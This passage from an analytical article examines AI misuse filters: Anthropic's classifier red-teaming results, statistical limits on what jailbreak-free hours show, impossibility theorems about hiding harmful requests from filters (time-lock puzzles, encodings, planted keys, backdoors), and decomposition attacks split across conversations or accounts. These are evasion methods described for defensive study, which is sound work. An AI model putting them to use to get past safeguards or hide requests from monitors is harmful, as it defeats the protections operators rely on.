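The tested prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. But the thousands of hours of red-teaming had tested the prototype, not this version. For the more practical version, Anthropic reported a test with 10,000 generated attacks, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Some of these attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but they weren't adapted in response to what this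 filter blocked.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a test with eight questions about chemical weapons to the public. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported no successes.

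Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't investigate users who repeatedly set them off. But a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week.

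### The 2026 version

The first version of the filter judged requests and replies separately, and attackers learnt to exploit this. Their attacks often made the model less useful. Two reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, so an attacker who gets past the filter may still receive poor advice. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that the loss varies between attacks, and someone could probably find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

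Their new exchange classifier instead checks the user's message first and then the reply, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. This increased the compute needed to run the filter by about 50%.

To reduce the cost, they added a cheaper classifier that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate one. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Since the first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, it can have a high false alarm rate without annoying users. But the second stage never sees what the first one misses. If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of harmful exchanges and the second a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the miss rate of the whole cascade is

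$$m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2.$$

With $m_1 = 2\%$ and $m_2 = 5\%$, for example, it is 6.9%.

The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at every token. The system averages these sums over recent tokens, so that a single misleading token doesn't trigger an alarm. When the average is high, an external classifier also reads the exchange, and the final score is

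$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already produces. It also tends to make different mistakes from the external classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone.

The table shows the results for all four designs. An attack is high-risk if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The compute figures are relative to the first design.

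| Design | High-risk attacks | Test queries | Attacks per 100,000 queries | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

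Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". The rate fell from 1.87 to 0.89 per 100,000 queries, but the lower figure is based on only two successful attacks. If both designs were equally easy to break and the attacks were independent, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 successful attacks about 25% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had eight successful attacks in 993,000 queries. By the same calculation, chance would produce so few about 4% of the time. But the protected models, questions and rewards also changed between tests, so the classifiers may not account for the whole difference.

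Anthropic also describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.38% is an increase measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the system flagged in a month of real traffic. The table gives a fairer comparison. The older design's refusal rate there was 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less than the final system.

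The probe reads the model's activations, so the filter is no longer purely external, and a school that rents a model through an ordinary interface can't build one like it. The red-teaming result applies only to the pair Anthropic tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the probe trained on its activations.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that used gradients to search for inputs that produced both a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations. Gradients show how small changes to the input affect the activations. Ordinary users of Claude have no access to gradients, so Anthropic may be right about those users, but the argument wouldn't hold for a model whose weights were public.

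### What the success criterion leaves out

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk attack must therefore have worked on six or seven of them. An attack that worked on five would not count as universal or high-risk. The software developer Simon Willison had already objected to the 2025 bounty's criterion because a jailbreak that works on only some questions can still reveal a concerning gap.

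Attackers can also combine methods. In the 2025 bounty, no single report had answers to all ten questions, but the reports together did. Four of them answered even the most resistant question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. When Sharma and colleagues combined each tester's reports, the best tester had six answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. They didn't combine reports from different testers, who in real life could share what they had found.

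The grading is also weak. A language model counts how many points an answer shares with answers from an unguarded model, which doesn't establish whether the instructions work. Sharma and colleagues found that long answers could score well through sheer volume, so many high-scoring answers were probably less useful than they looked. A short answer could also fail the test even if it contained the one fact that an attacker lacks.

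The criterion also assumes that harm requires many answers. In a simplified calculation, Sharma and colleagues assumed an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. Over ten steps, the chance of getting every answer is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but an attack that works on one question will often work on similar ones, so the true chance could be much higher. For some policies, a single answer is enough, and the school's filter has failed as soon as one pupil gets one essay.

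Cunningham and colleagues count attacks per query, so their results don't show separately how the system performs against gradual escalation. Testers in the earlier bounty did use gradual escalation, along with fragmentation. To support a claim about long conversations, a developer would need to record how much effort testers spent on them and how many turns each attack took.

### What hours without a success can show

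Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate:

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

For 1,700 hours, the bound is about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. At that rate, 100 attackers working 40 hours a week could still find about seven a week.

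The success rate also isn't constant. If participants in the public challenge spread their hours evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,640 hours by the end of the fifth day without anyone answering all eight questions. The formula would have given an upper bound of one success per 880 hours. Four people then succeeded in the remaining 1,060 hours, or one per 265 hours. By then they had learnt what the filter blocked. Anthropic had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have encouraged the best participants to keep going.

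Total hours also don't show how long each person kept trying. The only universal attack on the exchange classifier took its inventor 100 hours. A total of 1,700 hours could come from 17 testers who each worked that long, or from 170 testers who each stopped after ten hours.

A more careful reading uses $F(t)$, the probability that an attacker finds a universal jailbreak within $t$ hours. If $m$ independent testers each work for $t$ hours without success, the binomial bound gives, with 95% confidence,

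$$F(t) \le 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

The results from the 170 testers would show that at most 1.7% of similar attackers succeed within ten hours, but not how many succeed within 100 hours. The results from the 17 testers would show that at most 16% succeed within 100 hours. These estimates allow for people learning as they go, but still assume that they work separately and that future attackers resemble the testers. Developers could support such estimates by publishing how many testers continued for 10, 50 and 100 hours.

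However, attackers differ widely. Testers in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage cascade without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bound calculated from the bounty programme would not have applied to these experts.

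Attackers also share their methods. After someone publishes an attack, the next person may need only minutes to use it, however long it took to find. The hours spent finding an attack can therefore measure only the effort behind the first success.

### What outside experts have found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have examined. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack against one system. A system released six months later took more than seven hours to break and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

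In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) calls the time needed to break a system "a pretty rough metric", but it does show large differences within one system. His team took about five hours to break one model's defences on questions about biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Developers had concentrated their defences on biology, so a result for biological misuse shouldn't be taken as evidence about a filter's other rules. Davies also says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improve, so a filter that takes seven hours to break this year may take less next year, even if nobody changes it.

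More recent results follow the same pattern. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, says that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When programs do much of the searching, testers need to report queries and computing costs as well as human hours.

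OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures robustness to repeated attempts by automated attackers, which hold conversations with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes at a budget of $n$ only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. This is demanding, because even a small chance of unsafe help per attempt adds up. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI hadn't used these attackers in training. But OpenAI ran the tests without its production classifiers, so they measure the model's own refusals and provide no evidence about the filter.

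OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in another set of tests, on cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of attacks can explain part of such a gap. OpenAI says it expected earlier models to score lower on the fixed attacks in the system card because it had designed those attacks to break those models.

OpenAI also repeats the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer work, and then starts a new round of red-teaming. Both steps are necessary, because repeating old attacks can show only that the repair worked against those attacks. Attempts that failed before the repair also become weaker evidence, because the testers made them against a different filter.

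## Are there limits that no filter can escape?

Red-teaming can find failures in a filter, but it can't show whether a better filter would have none. Several groups have proved that no filter can be perfect for every policy or for every model. Their theorems don't give the miss rate of any filter that a school could buy, and most rest on assumptions that developers can remove, though doing so has drawbacks.

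### Form and meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish rules about a text's form, such as "no reply may contain a word from this list", from rules about its meaning, such as "no reply may explain how to cheat". A filter can always check a rule about form. But they argue that no filter can always correctly judge one kind of meaning, which is what a program does when someone runs it.

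Suppose the school's chatbot also writes programs for computing lessons, and its policy forbids programs that delete other pupils' files. One program searches for an odd perfect number and deletes the files if it finds one. (A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, is the sum of its smaller divisors.) To decide whether this program deletes anything, the filter would have to determine whether odd perfect numbers exist, a question mathematicians have worked on for centuries. Any other computation could replace the search, so a filter that was always right could tell for every computation whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem, on which Glukhov and colleagues rely, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Mathematicians call such properties undecidable.

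*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves a similar result for filters on a model that can produce every finite text. A filter that never makes a mistake is possible for decidable policies, where some program can always tell whether a text is forbidden, and for no others. Under an undecidable policy, a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also wrongly block infinitely many permitted texts.

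These may still be texts that hardly anyone wants. The filter could run each program for ten seconds on a sealed-off copy of the school's system and pass only programs that finish without deleting anything. If programs behave the same way outside the copy, no harmful one gets through, and the filter wrongly blocks only harmless programs that run for longer than ten seconds, few of which are homework. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* includes a proof that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter passes nothing forbidden and blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes. A finite set of texts accounts for nearly all use, and the filter passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else. But the proof doesn't show which texts in the set are permitted.

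Real applications also cap the length of replies, so there are only finitely many possible texts. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for every text, but the table would be too large to write. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the undecidability result doesn't technically apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Some policies can also be enforced without predicting what a program will do. For example, a monitor can enforce the school's rule exactly by blocking the "delete" command when the program calls it.

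Undecidability matters even less for a rule against essays. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* extends the result to texts that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an idealised reader who follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory.

### Replies in code

Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument, which also works for replies of limited length. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all texts of at most $n$ tokens and $P$ the permitted ones. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes. They also require the filter to treat a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it. They then prove that

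$$P = \emptyset \quad\text{or}\quad P = \Sigma^n,$$

so the filter must block everything or nothing. The proof takes any permitted text, such as "The library closes at five", and any forbidden one, such as an essay. Some code turns the essay into the sentence about the library. A filter that sees only the sentence can't know whether the pupil will turn it back into the essay, so it has to block the sentence.

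However, a code that turns this particular essay into that sentence must contain the essay, and a pupil who could write such a code wouldn't need the chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues note that attackers usually don't know the forbidden text, so they would have to use a general method, such as encryption. The coded reply then usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the code. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that read the input and output together, as an exchange classifier does. Such a filter could read the pupil's instructions for the code, but it might not be able to work out what complicated instructions do.

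### Prompts that only the model can decode

A harmful request can also be hidden in a message that looks ordinary. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

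Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps. The solver starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The answer is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

With $r = 2$, $n = 77$ and $t = 10$, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The maker of the puzzle knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$, so she can take a shortcut. She divides the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, keeps the remainder, 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$. When $n$ has hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time, or how to speed up the squarings by using more computers. Cryptographers have studied this problem for a long time but haven't proved that no faster method exists.

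In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to a puzzle. Until someone solves the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. Ordinary writing involves random choices, such as between "big" and "large", so the attacker can use the digits to make these choices and the message still reads naturally. A model with enough time can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter with much less time can't solve the puzzle, and it can't tell these messages from innocent ones unless the proof's cryptographic assumption is false.

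Such a filter blocks hidden requests and innocent prompts at almost the same rate. If $m$ is its miss rate on hidden requests and $f$ its false alarm rate on innocent prompts, then

$$m + f \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. To catch 90% of the hidden requests, the filter has to block nearly 90% of the innocent prompts.

Ball and colleagues proved related results for other filters. In the table, "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so an efficient filter may be slower than the model.

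| What the filter does | Main assumptions | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Much faster than the model |
| Blocks prompts | The model and the attacker share a secret key | All efficient filters |
| Blocks prompts | The model has a public key that the attacker knows | All efficient filters |
| Blocks replies | Time-lock puzzles exist, and a specially constructed rule defines harm | All efficient filters |
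| Rewrites prompts | A hidden mark survives the rewriting, and the model and the attacker share a key | All efficient filters |

Under the constructed rule, deciding whether a reply is harmful requires solving a puzzle that takes longer than the filter has. This could describe harm that becomes visible only later, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. The result is less relevant to a pupil who wants an essay, because she has to be able to decode the reply herself. However, she may have all evening to do so, while the filter has a second or two.

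### From constructed models to deployed ones

The theorem proves that models with undetectable harmful prompts exist, but not that any deployed model is one of them. The model in the main proof tries to decode every prompt as a puzzle and compares the result with a built-in list of harmful requests. If it finds no match, it answers the prompt normally. Ball and colleagues concede that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". They haven't shown that ordinary training produces such a model, so Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes further than the theorem. The conference version of the paper has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

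Whether the difference matters depends on what a developer claims. A single constructed model refutes the claim that an input filter works with every model, but the theorem neither supports nor refutes the claim that the filter works with one particular model. A developer who didn't train the model also has to consider the secret-key results, because whoever trained it could have built in a key.

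Ball and colleagues defend their contrived example by citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that looked like a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The precedent is a good reason to take such results seriously, but it doesn't indicate how likely this particular attack is. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) links the problem more directly to practice by noting that input filters in real products run with less computing power than the models they protect. A prompt can therefore require more decoding than the filter can do but no more than the model can.

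The main theorem also covers only input filters. The constructed model answers a hidden request much as an ordinary model would answer the same request if it were written plainly, so an output filter could recognise the harmful reply. To get past both filters, the hidden request would also have to ask for an encoded reply.

### How much harm a limited filter must let through

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) try to derive a limit for ordinary models. They assume that safety training makes harmful replies less likely but never impossible, and that the filter may query the model at most $q$ times for each prompt before it chooses an output. They claim that for every $q$ there is a constant $c_q > 0$ such that no such filter can reduce the rate of harmful outputs below $c_q$.

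The assumption about training is plausible, because a language model gives nearly every token some probability, but even a probability of one in $10^{30}$ counts as "never impossible". The claim is false as stated, since a filter that always refuses has a harmful rate of zero. It becomes true if the filter must deliver one of $q$ replies drawn from the model. If each reply to a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $q$ are harmful with probability $p^q$, which leaves the filter no safe choice. With $p = 0.3$, that probability is 0.8% for four draws and about four in a billion for 16. The limit stays high only for prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully, and a filter should refuse those prompts.

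Dutt and colleagues sketch two arguments for a larger minimum harmful rate. One again uses a constructed model whose harmful replies depend on a hidden cryptographic feature. The other applies to filters that learn only statistical averages about the model's replies. For these filters, the harmful rate is at least on the order of $d/m$, where $d$ measures how complicated the possible kinds of harm are and $m$ is the number of queries. This minimum falls towards zero as the filter makes more queries.

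They also tested several filters on real models. The table shows the share of harmful outputs for the simplest filter, which draws $q$ replies and delivers the one that looks least risky according to a list of keywords.

| Model | $q = 1$ | $q = 16$ | $q = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

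Dutt and colleagues interpret these figures as a plateau above zero, but all three rates were still falling between 16 and 64 draws. A keyword filter will also miss harmful replies that lack its keywords, however many replies it draws. The experiment used keywords and refusal phrases to classify outputs as harmful, and no human checked the classifications. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't definitive lower bounds for all safety mechanisms. The experiment is evidence about weak filters that must choose among a model's replies, and a filter that can recognise harm and refuse could do much better.

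### What it costs to avoid the limits

Developers can give the filter as much computing power as the model, which removes the gap that the time-lock proof needs. Ball and colleagues object that the developers could then use the filter as the chatbot, and that someone would still have to make sure the filter was safe. But a school could still benefit from renting two strong models from different companies, one to write replies and one to check them, because harmful content would have to get past both. This roughly doubles the computing cost and makes pupils wait longer. The second model also doesn't help if the first shares a secret key with an attacker. And the school couldn't save money with a two-stage cascade, because the cheap first stage wouldn't flag a well-hidden request.

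Another way is to restrict what users can write. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that accepts only pre-approved templates, such as a request to schedule a meeting with certain people on a certain date. The school could offer "Quiz me on [chapter]" and "Explain [term]", with lists to choose from. A choice among 1,000 templates carries only about ten bits of information, too little to hide a puzzle, and developers can check every template in advance. The assumption that innocent prompts are varied then no longer holds, but students can't ask questions in their own words. If any of the brackets accepted free text, users could hide messages there again. Restricting only the replies isn't enough, because a user who can give free instructions could tell the model to use two permitted replies as 0 and 1, and so collect a forbidden text bit by bit.

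A milder restriction is to rewrite each message in plain words before the model reads it, which disturbs word choices that could carry a hidden request. Ball and colleagues' result on rewriting applies only if a hidden mark survives the rewriting, and they say that fully provable marks of this kind are beyond the current state of the art. But rewriting would not suit a tutor that corrects a pupil's sentences, because the tutor needs to see the original wording.

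*Safety Beyond the Interface* recommends inspecting the model's internals, which removes the assumption that the filter can't see them. If a model decodes a hidden request, the decoded request probably leaves traces in the model's activations, which a probe might detect without repeating the computation. The drawback, as with other probes, is that the filter is tied to one model. Even full access to the model gives no general guarantee. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes research on backdoors, hidden functions that a secret key activates. The researchers proved that a backdoor can be as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break, although they worked with relatively simple models.

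Finally, developers can accept more refusals and drop the requirement that harmless messages get through. Blocking gibberish would affect few pupils, since only those learning about codes are likely to need a reply in random letters. But trying to catch more requests hidden in ordinary prose would block far too many harmless messages, because by the inequality above every extra percentage point of detection adds about one percentage point of false alarms. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* adds that refusals can cause harm by withholding warnings or remedies. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of overdoses also blocks advice on what to do after one.

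### What a long history adds

At turn 40, the model's input is the whole conversation, so an attacker has much more text to hide something in. In Ball and colleagues' construction, a puzzle with 2,048-bit numbers, a common size in cryptography, takes up more than 4,000 bits. If the pupil can encode two bits in her choice of each word, she needs over 2,000 words. That is far too long for a typical message, but it would fit in a few dozen messages.

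Long conversations also make simpler methods possible. At turn 2, a pupil could tell the chatbot that "the weather report" will mean her history essay, and at turn 30 ask for a longer weather report. A filter can interpret the phrase correctly only if it still has turn 2. The pupil can also change the meaning several times, so the filter has to track every change in order. The model may manage this when a smaller filter fails, even with the same text.

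Glukhov and colleagues describe a stronger possibility, based on cryptographic methods that let two parties agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads every message between them. If the user and the model did this, they could encrypt the rest of their conversation, and a filter that had read every message still couldn't decode it. But the model would have to store its part of the secret between turns, and an ordinary language model has no private memory of a conversation. It works from the text, including any hidden reasoning, and from whatever its tools have stored, so a filter that reads all of these would find the secret. The filter wouldn't find a key that the model had memorised during training. Glukhov and colleagues say an attacker might arrange this by planting the key in the training data.

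## What if the harm is spread over several conversations or accounts?

A session-level filter checks everything in one conversation, but a user can start a new conversation at any time, and often a new account too. Limiting what someone collects in total requires linking that person's conversations, and the text may not contain the information needed to do that.

### Facts that are sensitive only together

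Suppose the company whose chatbot must keep the staff prize winner secret has 16 employees. Eight work in accounts, eight joined in 2019, and the winner is the only person in both groups. One employee asks the chatbot which department the winner works in, and another asks in a separate conversation which year the winner joined. Each answer alone matches eight employees, but the two colleagues can identify the winner by sharing their answers.

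Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of rules like this one. An ordinary property is a set $P$ of permitted executions, and a system satisfies it if every execution the system can produce is in $P$. A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of permitted sets of executions. If $T$ is the set of everything the system can produce, the two conditions are

$$T \subseteq P \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \in H.$$

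Let $A$ be the conversation about the department and $B$ the one about the year. A chatbot that can produce only $A$ or only $B$ does not reveal the winner. If the rule were an ordinary property of conversations, $A$ and $B$ would therefore both be in $P$, and a chatbot that can produce both would satisfy the rule, even though it reveals the winner. To prevent this, a filter that reads one conversation at a time has to refuse one of the two questions to everybody.

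Developers can avoid this by treating everything that happens on the server as one long execution. "No person receives both facts" is then a safety property of that execution, so a monitor could enforce it by recording the facts each person has received. But the server identifies accounts rather than people, and it has no record of what colleagues tell each other in person.

### Measuring what an attacker learns

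Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the harm in permitted answers by how much they change an attacker's beliefs. If the attacker gives the correct forbidden answer a probability of $p$ before the conversations and $p'$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p' \log_2 \frac{p'}{p}.$$

A colleague who knows nothing gives the winner a probability of 1/16. Learning only the department or only the year raises it to 1/8, a leakage of $\tfrac18 \log_2 2 = 0.125$ bits. Learning both raises it to 1, a leakage of 4 bits. The factor $p'$ gives less weight to changes that leave the attacker unsure. Without it, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as a rise from 10% to 90%.

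A filter meets Glukhov and colleagues' standard if no question leaks more than $\varepsilon$ on average to any attacker in a specified set. For $k$ questions in separate conversations, they bound the total leakage by $k\varepsilon$ plus a term that measures how much the answers depend on each other. They say this term is zero, leaving a bound of $k\varepsilon$, if all the answers follow from a single true fact.

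The prize example shows that the leaks from separate answers can exceed their sum. The winner's identity determines both answers, and each leaks 0.125 bits, but together they leak 4 bits instead of at most 0.25. The sum is a correct upper limit for mutual information, the usual measure, which averages over every possible winner. Glukhov and colleagues count only the forbidden answer, and two common facts that rarely occur together can identify one person much faster than the average suggests.

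In this example, developers can make the bound valid by including attackers who already know one of the facts. For them, the other fact raises the probability from 1/8 to 1 and leaks 3 bits. The bound for two questions is then 6 bits, which is too large to protect the secret. To make $\varepsilon$ small, the chatbot would have to withhold at least one of the facts nearly every time.

In an earlier version of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a filter that returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and an empty reply otherwise. If the worst question leaks $L$ bits, the filter meets the standard with $t = \varepsilon/L$, and the chatbot's average usefulness falls to the same fraction of its unfiltered level. With $L = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chatbot would answer one question in 30. The limit is an average, so an attacker who gets an answer to the worst question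 still learns all 3 bits.

The 2025 version gives a limit on how much an honest user can learn through any filter that meets the standard. The limit is $\varepsilon$ plus allowances for how much the user's question differs from the forbidden one and how much the answer tells an attacker about harmless matters. This matters most for someone who needs the same facts as the attacker, such as the employee planning the seating for the ceremony.

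### When a refusal gives the answer away

Statistical databases have a similar problem, because they answer questions about groups but must hide the values of individuals. Suppose a database has revealed that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carla is £90,000, and someone then asks for the highest salary among Ana and Ben. If that salary is also £90,000, the answer doesn't show which of them earns it. If it is lower, the answer would show that Carla earns £90,000, so the system refuses to answer. But anyone who knows how the system works can work out Carla's salary from the refusal.

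Database researchers call this problem query auditing, and their remedy is to base each refusal only on the questions and the answers already given. A user could then have predicted the refusal, and so learns nothing from it. The system must therefore also refuse some questions whose true answers would have been harmless. The random filter follows the same principle, since it decides without looking at the content of the answer. Databases can also add random noise to their figures, but a chatbot can't easily do the same to an explanation.

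### Watching a user's whole history

Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting questions across separate conversations, using multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. This extracted more information than an automated jailbreak did, even with filters on inputs and outputs. However, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that two well-guarded models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection these came from when asked directly, so attackers would have little reason to split such questions up.

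Brown and colleagues therefore built *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, a method for producing harder questions. In their threat model, the attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The defender can follow each account across conversations. A question enters the collection only if strong models without strict safeguards agree on the answer, guarded models refuse it and weak models usually get it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions, and the researchers made another 15 on computer security.

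Splitting the biology questions helped attackers most against the models that refused most often. GPT-5's score rose from 1.3% when attackers asked directly to 50.6% when they split the questions, although some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

The researchers then tested whether classifiers could recognise the parts of a split question. They measured area under the curve, on which guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.60 on single messages from split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After further training on examples of both, it scored 0.76 and 0.89.

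An attacker can evade a monitor that reads only a user's last few dozen messages by asking harmless questions until the harmful messages fall outside that window. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious messages, however old, and judges them together. With this memory, the retrained Llama Guard's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while the larger Llama 3 70B's rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Part of the larger model's gain may come from the retrained Llama Guard, which chose the messages for it.

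Attackers could still raise the false alarm rate considerably by mixing in more harmless questions. The simulated users' harmless messages are parts of the older exam-style questions, so the test doesn't show how often the monitor would flag ordinary people.

All these results assume one account per attacker. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can switch accounts, but point out that getting new ones takes effort and that frequent switching may itself look suspicious. They also cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved. Anthropic didn't say how the attackers divided the work among these accounts, so the case doesn't show whether monitoring each account separately would have been enough.

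### Two situations that look the same

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who use accounts that the service can't connect. Suppose a forbidden essay needs notes on the causes, events and consequences of the French Revolution, and three new accounts each ask for one of these. The accounts may belong to one pupil who will combine the notes, or to three pupils revising different topics.

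If the requests, their timing and everything else available to the service are the same in both cases, any filter makes the same decisions in both. If the filter makes random choices, the proof compares runs with the same random numbers. If the filter lets all three answers through, one pupil gets a forbidden essay in the first case and nobody does in the second.

Reading the model's replies or activations doesn't help the filter, because the same model computes them from the same requests. They may show what an answer contains, but not who will combine it with other answers. The filter may use clues such as similar wording or regular timing if the attacker leaves any, so the result applies only to attackers who leave none.

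Sun and colleagues then calculated the best trade-off for an attacker who plans everything in advance and never retries. They assume that the attacker's request for each part looks like the harmless requests for the same part. For each forbidden task, let $d_h$ be the number of harmless requests for the part that the fewest harmless users want, and let $D$ be the sum over all tasks. If the filter blocks $B$ of these harmless requests on average, the lowest possible attack success rate is

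$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

Suppose 10 harmless pupils ask about the causes, 40 about the events and 50 about the consequences. Blocking every request about the causes would stop the essay and affect the fewest harmless pupils, 10 of the 100. If the school accepts only one wrongful block on average, the filter can block these requests only 10% of the time, so the attack succeeds 90% of the time. The filter can't do better because it can't tell the attacker's request from the ten harmless ones about the causes.

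This result can change depending on how harmless requests are grouped into accounts. If all ten requests about the causes come from a teacher's months-old account, and attackers always use new accounts, the filter can refuse that topic to new accounts and affect almost no one else. In Sun and colleagues' data, such a rule stopped every attack with a false alarm rate of about 0.8% when harmless users had stable, recognisable accounts. When harmless users also arrived through new accounts, stopping every attack required a false alarm rate of 17.5%. A chatbot that people can use without logging in is close to this second case.

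### What retries change

If an attacker can make $R$ attempts at each part, the filter has to block all of them. It then also blocks harmless users again and again when they retry. Let $\beta$ be the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, and let $d$ be $D$ as a share of the harmless requests. The lowest attack success rate becomes

$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right\}.$$

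In the essay example, $d$ is 0.1, so with $\beta = 1\%$ the attack succeeds 90% of the time with one attempt per part, 95% with two and 98% with five. Extra attempts also eliminate the favourable case with recognisable accounts. In Sun and colleagues' data, the success rate under the same 1% limit rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

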